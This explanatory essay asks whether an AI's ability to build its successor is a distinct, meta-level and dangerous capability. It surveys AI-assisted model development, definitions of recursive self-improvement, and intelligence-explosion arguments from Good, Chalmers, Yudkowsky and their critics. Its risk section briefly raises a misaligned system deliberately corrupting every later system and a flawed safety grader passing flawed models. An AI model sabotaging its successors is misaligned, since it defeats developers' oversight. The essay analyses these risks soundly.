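# Is the Ability to Build More Capable AI a Distinct and Dangerous Capability?

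## What it means for an AI system to build its successor

An AI system builds a successor when it does a substantial part of the work of making another AI system that is meant to be more capable than the first. AI companies already give a good deal of this work to their existing models, though none has reported a model that did all of it alone.

Researchers disagree about what kind of ability building a successor is. Some think it is unlike anything else an AI system can do, because it produces a system that learns and may in turn build better learners. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such machines would bring on an "intelligence explosion", a term that now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Others think building a successor takes only ordinary research skill (programming, running experiments, interpreting results)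 applied to one more subject. The answer matters because a developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities has to decide whether this one needs its own test and safeguards.

### Learning algorithms

A conventional program does what a programmer has written out. In a conventional spam filter, for example, the programmer writes rules that block any message offering a prize or any sender on a list. When spammers start writing "pr1ze", the programmer has to add a rule for that spelling, because the filter catches only what a person has already thought to block.

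A learning algorithm is a program that changes another program's behaviour by fitting it to data or experience. For a spam filter, it can be very short. The filter stores a number for every word, starting at zero, and calls a message spam if the numbers for its words add up to more than zero. The learning algorithm goes through mail that people have already labelled and corrects the numbers after each mistake, by adding one to the number for every word in a spam message that got through and subtracting one from the number for every word in a genuine message that the filter blocked.

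Suppose the first message is "claim your prize", labelled as spam. Its words' scores total zero, so the filter wrongly lets it through, and the correction raises all three scores to one. The second message, "your meeting moved", is genuine. The filter wrongly blocks it because "your" now scores one. The correction returns "your" to zero and lowers "meeting" and "moved" to minus one. After two messages, "prize" counts towards spam and "meeting" counts against it, though nobody wrote a rule about either word. There are two programs here, a filter that sorts mail and a learning algorithm that makes filters. The same algorithm would make a complaint detector if it were given customer letters labelled "complaint" or "other".

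Today's large models also learn their tasks from examples instead of hand-written instructions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model is a neural network, made of layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights, much as the numbers in the spam filter moved up and down. Building a successor therefore means doing the work around the learning, and that work has several steps.

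### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers begin by gathering text, images and other material from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful content, and standardising what remains. AI systems can do much of the filtering, and they can also write new training material, called synthetic data. In one common technique, distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student usually ends up weaker than the teacher, so it does not count as a successor even though an AI system was heavily involved in making it.

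The next steps are to design the architecture, which is the plan of the network, and to write the code that trains it. AI systems can write and test that code, and they can search for better methods. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), cites two early examples, work from 2016 in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and work from 2022 in which it designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. The 2016 work is a case of meta-learning, which means learning or searching for the learning algorithm itself. For the spam filter, meta-learning would be a search for a better correction rule than "add one, subtract one". A more routine contribution is to make existing code faster. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tests each new model on this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff give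 the model code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

The large training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips do the calculating, and no researcher, human or artificial, can do it for them. What engineers do is watch for trouble and fix it. At Anthropic a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes similar help in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026): its research team used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the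 training run for that very release. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line.)

Pre-training gives a base model broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics or programming a program can check them. An AI system can write the practice problems, build the checkers or stand in for the human judges. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* points to AI supervision of this kind as early as 2022. Handing this step to an AI system is delicate because the rewards help shape what the new model pursues. A model that pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended is misaligned.

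In evaluation, developers measure what the model can do, where it fails and whether it is dangerous. AI systems can write tests, run them and interpret the results. During early testing of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a researcher at OpenAI wanted to know how much more work the model got done per turn. The model wrote several simple text classifiers to estimate things such as how often it asked for clarification and how users responded. It then ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

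The last step is release, when developers connect the model to an interface, content filters and tools, and then open it to users. OpenAI's engineers had Codex adapt the software around the model and adjust the number of chips in service as traffic rose. For building a successor, though, the public launch matters less than when the company's own researchers start working with the new model, which can be earlier.

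OpenAI called GPT‑5.3‑Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", but the model's role was more modest than that suggests. Early versions found faults, tracked patterns and analysed data for people who had decided what to build.

AI development also doesn't divide neatly into a sequence of steps. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to list all the work that AI research involves. Epoch AI considered sorting the work by stage of training but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing experiment code would appear at several stages. It instead sorted more than sixty tasks by activity (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Such ratings are a way to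 measure the automation of AI research, meaning AI systems doing, in part or in full, AI research and development work that people did before.

OpenAI has since sorted its own researchers' use of agents by the same six activities in *Research acceleration* (2026). Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That small fraction is only weak evidence that agents do little planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. OpenAI adds that people still choose its research goals, which ideas and findings to pursue further, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system. AI can therefore take over part of every step from data to release, but at OpenAI people still make the decisions.

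### Three processes under one name

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI helps to make better AI, which helps to make still better AI. Ord uses the term roughly this broadly, counting even cases where humans do almost all of the work. RSI is full when the loop needs no human work. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Leading companies are split in the same way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others count only the autonomous version. Because the term is used for at least three different processes, two companies can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

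One way an AI system can help build its successor is by assisting human researchers, which happens daily. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using coding agents every day, and Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak, non-autonomous improvement loops as arguably already at work.

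Another is AI that does the research and trains a new model, with people contributing little or nothing between one model and the next. Jack Clark of Anthropic has described a future in which each new version of Claude, in words quoted by Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement". Anthropic says it is not there yet. OpenAI's targets include some intermediate steps. It says it has reached an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated "researcher" it wants by March 2028 would, according to Fortune (2026), set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still wants that researcher to work under human supervision, so even this would fall short of AI building its successor on its own. Loose wording hides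 such differences. Elon Musk said in March that every successive Grok model "is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated.

In the third process, the one the word "self" brings to mind, a program rewrites itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this "hard" RSI. The system changes its own design to become more efficient and keeps its memories and goals. In "easy" RSI, by contrast, model A trains model B from scratch. According to the post, neural networks may not allow the hard kind at all. One reply objects that the two kinds lie on a continuum, and some small cases do fall between them. *ReSI* (2026) describes one such case, an AI research agent called AIDE², in which each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the version edited in the next round.

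A system can rewrite itself without improving recursively. *ReSI* uses computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between systems that only modify themselves, systems that improve while their algorithm stays fixed, and systems in which each new version is better at improving the versions after it. A spam filter that updates its word counts each night is an example of the second kind, because it gets better at catching spam but not at improving itself.

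Recursive improvement does not require a system to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. It is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. One of the paper's examples is AlphaEvolve, which combines proposals from a language model with search and automated scoring. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms and computing procedures, some of them relevant to AI development, but people supply its objectives, infrastructure and evaluation arrangements. Someone looking only for a program that edits its own code could miss a loop that spans a whole company. Heavy use of AI in research does not prove that such a loop exists, however, because the AI may not relieve the main bottlenecks, such as scarce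 computing power.

### Is it distinct, is it "meta", is it dangerous?

The dispute over successor-building runs three questions together:

1. Is the ability distinct from general research skill, so that a system could have much of one and little of the other?
2. Is it a meta-capability, an ability whose product is other abilities?
3. Is it dangerous in a way that other abilities are not?

The three questions may have different answers, because making a special product may not take a special skill, and such a skill may not be especially dangerous. For example, the ability could be meta without being distinct. A system that is good at science in general could use the same skill to write and test code that predicts the shapes of proteins and code that trains a language model, though only the second task produces a new set of abilities. Anthropic expects something like this, since it thinks that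 systems capable of automated AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

An ability can also be distinct without being dangerous. A small program that can only search for better ways to train neural networks has a skill separate from general research ability. The methods it finds help other programs learn, but it has no goals for a successor to inherit and no means of acting in the world. At most, people would notice a modest saving in training time.

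Danger does not have to come from an unusual skill or product. Ord lists several ways in which recursive self-improvement might be dangerous, including that it could speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them, and that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system after it. Sienicki and Sienicki call recursive improvement a possible "risk amplifier", neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe, and note that it might also improve safety testing. An AI system whose only job is to grade the safety tests of new models produces verdicts and creates no ability. But if it has a blind spot, it may pass a flawed model, which the developer may then use to grade the next one. An AI system that marks school essays can make the same sort of mistake, but the essays it passes are not used to mark other essays.

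## The view that making a learner is a special kind of ability

Most programming produces a finished product, such as a payroll program, but a learning algorithm can itself produce a chess player, a translator or a spam filter, depending on the data. Some researchers conclude that the ability to make learners differs in kind from other abilities, because it gives a system a way to gain more abilities instead of adding just one.

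### From the child machine to AI-generating algorithms

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) came to the idea by estimating the labour of programming a machine to pass for a person in conversation. He doubted that the machine would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need some fifty years to write that much. He proposed instead to program a child's mind and then educate it, hoping that a child's brain was "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets" and so easy to imitate. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that raising such a machine would take less than 1% of the labour of programming an adult mind directly.

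Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. AI companies now use AI systems to do part of the experimenter's job.

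Hall asked how far such improvement could go. He drew an analogy with universality in computing. A pocket calculator can do only a few things, but a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hall wondered whether learning has a similar level, above which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguished this from the ability to build an equal, since people might one day build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without either being able to build anything more intelligent.

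The evidence against such a level was considerable in 2007. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, and decades of programs meant to improve themselves had all stopped improving. Hall still concluded that the level exists, mainly because of the scientific community. Memory, lifespan and the ideas of the day limit each scientist, yet science as a whole has shown no upper bound on what it can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could in principle imitate a whole community. This argument is suggestive at best, since a few centuries without a visible limit can't show that there is none. Hall's forecast that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, has also held up poorly, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code.

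In *The Master Algorithm*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos (2015) made the case from everyday machine learning. A learner a few hundred lines long can generate a program of millions of lines, then do the same for a different problem. Domingos wrote that earlier revolutions automated manual and then mental work, but machine learning "automates automation itself". The economist Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Mitchell made a similar claim in *Science*, writing that machine learning can speed up automation. They added that experts agreed little on which tasks it does well.

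Domingos compared the machine-learning expert to a farmer, who chooses the seeds, sows and waters while the crop grows by itself. In a series of blog posts in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered what would happen if the process could also improve the part that does the improving. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, he noted, but the organisms it produces have not changed how it works, except in rare cases such as the arrival of sexual reproduction. Scientists build on earlier science, but they still use brains that no scientist has redesigned. In both cases the products accumulate while the process that makes them stays nearly fixed, whereas an AI system able to redesign itself would have no such fixed layer.

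Yudkowsky expected the difference to be drastic. According to the summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process good at developing other processes should either stall or take off when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to advance at a human pace. This prediction is part of the argument for an intelligence explosion, and the distinction between the two levels can be sound even if the prediction is wrong. Yudkowsky described his reasoning at this stage as analogy.

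In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune turned the idea into a research programme by proposing "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for general AI instead of leaving people to design it piece by piece. The search would cover the network's architecture, the learning algorithm that trains it, and the environments in which it learns. People would still write the search algorithm and pay for the computing. Clune was optimistic because learned parts of AI systems had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. Researchers have since built systems that discovered learning algorithms.

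### Four marks of a maker of learners

The view rests on four claims about what is special in making a learner:

1. The product works in any domain that has data.
2. The maker need not have the skill it brings about.
3. The product can exceed its maker.
4. The product can itself make makers.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, illustrates the second claim. Its developers gave it the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network estimated which moves were promising and which side was likely to win. AlphaZero played against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations before each move. After each batch of games, the learning algorithm adjusted the weights so that the network would better predict the moves chosen by the search and the results of the games. As the network improved,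 the search improved too, and this produced better games to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world, after about four hours of training. It also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. No human, including its developers, could play chess at its level. To build it, the developers needed to understand neural networks, search and computer hardware, along with the rules of each game.

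An observer at a chess tournament among those developers would have learned how well they played, but almost nothing about how well their program would play. The same holds when the developer is an AI system. Suppose a system can write and run training code but loses at chess to an average club player. An evaluator who tests only its chess will report that it is weak, but given enough chips and a few days, the system might produce a program that beats every human. Tests of a system's own performance therefore do not set an upper limit on what the programs it builds can do.

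The second claim is strongest for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Chess is an unusually good case because the rules settle who has won, so a computer can score millions of games without human help. The number of games matters because, as Turing noted, if a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. No program can reliably assess whether a piece of advice to a divorcing couple was good. A maker that can't judge such advice either will struggle to train a good adviser, unless it has many examples from people who can.

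Turing also foresaw that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it and only partly able to predict its behaviour, whereas a programmer ordinarily wants a clear picture of what the machine is doing at each moment. AlphaZero's developers, for example, could inspect every line of the training code without learning why the program sacrificed a particular bishop.

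The third claim is only that a product can exceed its maker, though a distilled model usually does not. A learner exceeds its maker when it has something the maker lacked, such as more practice, better data or a reliable way to find out which answers are right.

The fourth claim does not hold for AlphaZero. It can only play its games and can't write a learning algorithm, so building it doesn't produce another developer. The same is true of most learned programs, such as spam filters. A language model that can write and debug training code is different because it learns some of the skills that were used to make it. The fourth claim thus separates building a successor from ordinary machine learning, and the case for a special ability depends on it most.

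### Engineers, schools, evolution and compilers

Human engineers already make learners, so the ability is not new. A defender of the view can accept this, because an ability can differ in kind from others without being new. Building a language model, for example, is a different kind of task from building a bridge. When an AI system does the building, the maker and the product are also the same sort of thing. A good model doesn't improve its engineer's brain, but a good enough one can take over the engineer's next project. This reply preserves the distinction, but it also implies that the ability is the same as before and only its holder is new.

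Schools are a harder case for the view. A running coach can train athletes who are faster than the coach ever was, and some of those athletes become coaches. So a teacher, like an AI developer, can produce a learner with more skill than the teacher has, and that learner can go on to train others. Turing divided the problem into a child program and its education, which suggests an answer. A school provides only the education and has to take the child's brain as it comes, whereas an AI developer can also change the learner. A school must also start again with every pupil, while a company can copy a trained model as often as its hardware allows. But copying only makes production cheaper and faster, so control over the learner's design looks like the only difference in kind.

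One objection to this view is that evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, so the ability to make a learner can't require intelligence. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* instead uses evolution to support the view. A sceptic, speaking as early humans are learning to talk, points out that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without transforming the world. A believer replies that the first molecule that copied itself is the one precedent for so large a change. On this account, a new kind of maker appears very rarely and changes a great deal when it does. Two examples chosen with hindsight can't establish that as a rule, but evolution does show that a maker can produce something far more capable than itself. Evolution was also slow, while a designer who can reason about causes doesn't have to wait for random mutations.

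Some programs already help build their own successors without getting better at the task. Programmers routinely use a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run, to compile its own next version. The result may be faster, but as The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) points out, an optimised compiler "cannot compile better". It will never find an optimisation that the earlier version missed, so any new one has to come from a programmer.

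Tools that improve other tools also existed long before AI. The economist Robin Hanson opened his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later collected in a book, by discussing tools that improve one another in cycles. A lathe, for instance, can cut the parts for a more precise lathe. Here, too, a person supplies the better design, while an AI system that helps build its successor may supply some of it. People at AI companies still choose the goals and most of the plans, so today's models differ from a lathe in degree. The difference would grow as the models took over more of the design.

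### No learner is best at everything

The first claim, that a learner works in any domain with data, conflicts with a mathematical result. Suppose a spam filter has finished training and two new messages arrive. Both could be spam, both could be genuine, or there could be one of each, in either order. Whatever the filter predicts, it will be right about both messages in one of these four cases, about one message in two of them, and about neither in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, the filter will get one out of two right on average, the same as tossing a coin, so its training hasn't helped, and a cleverer filter would do no better.

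The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning algorithms in 1996, extends this to learners in general. All learners do equally well on cases they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every pattern the world could contain. A learner that does better on some patterns must therefore do worse on others.

The theorem is correct, but its average gives most of the weight to worlds without any order. In our world, messages that promise prizes will tend to be spam tomorrow if they are spam today, so a filter that assumes some continuity will do better than chance. Every useful learner contains such an assumption about which patterns to expect, called an inductive bias. Domingos acknowledges in *Prologue to The Master Algorithm* that each of the five main schools of machine learning has a learner that could in principle handle any domain, but that in practice each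 is good for some things and not others.

Hall treats inductive bias as one of the main arguments against unlimited learners. The faster a system learns, the stronger its bias has to be, and a strong bias narrows what it can learn. His answer again relies on the scientific community. A single scientist with the wrong bias may never see the solution, but a community can try many biases until one fits. By the same reasoning, a system that can build new learners has an advantage over any single learner, because it can replace a learner whose assumptions don't suit the problem.

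But the search for a better learner has its own biases, so the theorem applies to it too. Hall also appeals to Ray Solomonoff's formal method of prediction, which would find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. These arguments do not give a learner that works everywhere, but they support a weaker version of the first claim, that a maker of learners can reach any domain whose patterns suit some learner it can find.

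### Data and computing power

A learning algorithm is of little use without data and the chips to process it. "No data? Nothing to learn," writes Domingos. AlphaZero generated its own data by playing against itself, but it used about 5,000 specialised chips to do so. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analyses how theoretical limits on computation also restrict programs that improve themselves.

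Building a learner can be a special skill even if it requires data and chips, just as an architect without bricks is still an architect. A better learning algorithm also gets more out of the same resources, so the skill can partly make up for a shortage. The objection bears more on whether the ability is dangerous than on whether it is distinct. A system that knows how to build a successor but can't obtain the chips can't train one at the frontier, and whoever controls the chips can stop it. For an evaluator, the question AlphaZero raises therefore becomes what a system could train with the data and computing power it can obtain.

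### Getting better at tasks and getting better at improving

A system can make better learners without getting better at making them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Yampolskiy's distinction and call recursive self-improvement weak when the method of improvement stays fixed and strong when the method improves as well. Yudkowsky's argument requires the strong kind. The paper's example of the weak kind is neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a network and keeps the best. The program makes better learners, but its search method stays the same and its returns diminish.

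Zhang and colleagues classify nearly all current language models and agents as weak, and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong level. They cite several attempts that stalled. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Models that revise their answers without outside feedback often make them worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, still depends on benchmarks and standards that people set.

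These results are evidence against a system being able to improve itself in isolation. They apply less to an AI company, where each new model can have fresh data, more chips and tests written by people. A successor built there can be much better than the model that helped build it, even if that model could not have improved itself on its own.

Zhang and colleagues trace the difficulty to a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms have given rise to more complex organisms. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He designed a machine above that level. It has a part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a part that copies blueprints, a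 controller, and a blueprint of the whole machine. The controller has the blueprint copied, has a new machine built from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine so that it can reproduce too. Later generations inherit any change to the blueprint that leaves the builder, copier and controller working.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture a similar threshold for AI. They argue that to keep improving without outside help, a system needs a description of itself complete enough to simulate its own behaviour and predict the effects of changing itself. They prove results about formally defined programs of this kind, but say that applying these results to language models remains conditional. Current models have only partial and unreliable information about their own workings, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can read and change their own weights.

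The conjecture concerns a system that modifies itself, which is only one way an AI system might contribute to a better one. A system that trains a successor from scratch needs to understand the successor's code, data and tests, but it doesn't need a complete description of itself. Human engineers, for example, built AlphaZero without a complete description of their own brains.

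## The argument that better builders lead to an intelligence explosion

If an AI system's successor is also better at building AI, it can take over building the next system. The argument for an intelligence explosion is that this would repeat, with each round bringing at least as much improvement as the one before.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in a few lines of a paper that is mostly about meaning and memory in the brain. Good did not offer it as a reason to stop, since the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument has four steps:

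1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's definition and his remark about design are hard to dispute, and it follows from them that the machine would be better than humans at designing machines. The intelligence explosion needs more support than he gave, although he thought it also followed "unquestionably". As Ord points out, the passage leaves implicit that the design process repeats.

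*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) explains how the repetition would begin. Suppose people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than they are at designing machines. Then it can design something better than the best machine people can design, and so something better than itself. The next round is less certain, because Good defines an ultraintelligent machine only by comparison with people, which does not guarantee that its successor will be a better designer than it is. The definition also does not specify the size of the improvements, so they could shrink with each new machine.

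### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers, a philosopher, restated the argument as a series of steps, so that an opponent would have to say which one is wrong. He distinguished AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise has an exception for what he called defeaters, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

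Chalmers's main argument that human-level AI will arrive is that evolution produced the brain without foresight, so people should be able to produce something equivalent, if only by simulating a brain closely enough.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because improving a simulation's accuracy only makes it closer to the original brain. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training, and they have done both with each generation of frontier models. This premise therefore looks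 stronger now than it did in 2010, at least if human-level AI comes from machine learning.

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose the first machine beyond human level is 10% more intelligent than its makers. If every later machine also improves on its maker by 10%, intelligence will have grown more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, as in Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, the machines will never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine's makers. Only the first case is an intelligence explosion, even though every machine in both cases designs a better one, as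 Good said it could.

Chalmers thought that, if anything, a 10% gain in one generation would lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next. His evidence was that Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis would hold over many generations. Thorstad adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines. It also isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything. These objections succeed and leave the thesis with little direct support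 in Chalmers's paper.

Chalmers also stated the argument without mentioning intelligence, which avoids the confusion between intelligence and design. This version needs only some ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. Programming might be such an ability. A runaway improvement in programming would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, improved along with it. Chalmers thought this more plausible for science than for happiness. He also noted that the process could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, if it was good enough at improving itself or designing other systems.

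Chalmers distinguished this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines only get faster. If human-level AIs take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster AIs will need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These periods add up to four years, so speed would become infinite by then if physics allowed it. He expected physical limits to prevent this, but he thought a large gain in speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if gains in intelligence were shrinking.

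### Returns on thinking about thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated proportionality as a question about investment. A system can use its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power, which allow it to do more thinking. Yudkowsky asked how much more thinking the system gets back for the thinking it puts in.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron split a uranium atom, the atom released more neutrons, which could split other atoms. The reaction grew if each neutron led on average to more than one new neutron, and died away if it led to fewer. At the final setting the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the gradual breakdown of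 other atoms, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If all the neutrons had come immediately, with the same average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates how much each round produces from the delay before the next one, though he did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

He then described three possible futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further improvement takes exponentially more computing power. Millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician accomplish only slightly more than one, so hardly anyone pays to run them. In the "intelligence combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially as intelligent people reinvested their discoveries for generations. Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", a system improves its own software or acquires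 more computers, and the returns are high and fast enough for it to race ahead.

Yudkowsky supported the explosion by returning to his point that people have never redesigned their own brains, which makes past economic growth a poor guide to machines that can redesign themselves. He also argued from human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence against the fizzle, but Yudkowsky called his summary of it incredibly oversimplified, and a step that was easy for natural selection may be hard for an engineer. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

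### Many copies of one researcher

Recent versions of the argument depend less on a single brilliant machine. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with an AI system that can do any research job a person could do remotely at an AI company. Once the company has trained such a system, it can run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers. The copies look for better software, which here means everything except the chips, including architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. When they succeed, the same chips can run more copies or better ones, which then look for the next improvement.

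*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it further. The paper's 22 authors include well-known academics and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so it does not independently confirm the Forethought report.

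Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware alone could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, though they allow that the figure could be ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies currently employ thousands. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that all of the hardware would be used for research. Twenty million researchers would also duplicate a great deal of each other's work, but the argument does not need all of them to be useful. Chan and colleagues suggest that in the reverse case, where companies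 had a tenth as many human researchers, progress would probably slow dramatically.

They also argue that, under full automation, the workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Ord observes that a model of this kind, if it counts only efficiency, describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Counting only efficiency also avoids an assumption Chalmers had to make, that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability. If an AI system needs half the computing power, twice as many copies can run on the same chips. The argument then depends on whether twice as many AI researchers can find the next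 improvement at least as quickly, even though it is harder to find.

### Why software could go round faster than hardware

AI systems could help design better chips as well as better software. But a company with a better chip design still has to manufacture the chips and may have to build a factory first, which takes years. A better training method works on chips the company already owns, and according to Chan and colleagues, the improved system can start doing research almost immediately. Better chips are like the late neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor. They add to growth, but a loop that has to wait for them can't grow quickly.

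Software research also suits AI systems. It happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how to do it. An agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the result is better, without waiting for a laboratory or a factory.

Training time could still limit the speed of the loop, however clever the researchers are, because a frontier training run can take three months or more. Forethought suggests that more efficient training would shorten the runs. Developers can also improve the same model several times after pre-training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how much they can help.

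### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than an average human's. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence and that intelligence can be measured. Because he objects to the claims about growth, the fact that AI systems now do much more AI research does not rebut his objection.

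He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most models of an explosion assume faster growth. Rapid growth also tends to end. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the world's population to infinity by 2026, but growth slowed, and a 2019 United Nations projection shows the population levelling off at about 11 billion.

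Defenders mostly agree that growth would end. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he argues that a model can be good if it fits for a while before some limit takes over. If that limit is many orders of magnitude away, ability could increase enormously before reaching it. Chan and colleagues make a smaller claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Their argument requires only that years of progress happen in months or less, and they call the evidence for that preliminary. This smaller claim needs less evidence, but a few years of progress in a few months might not produce machines far more intelligent than humans.

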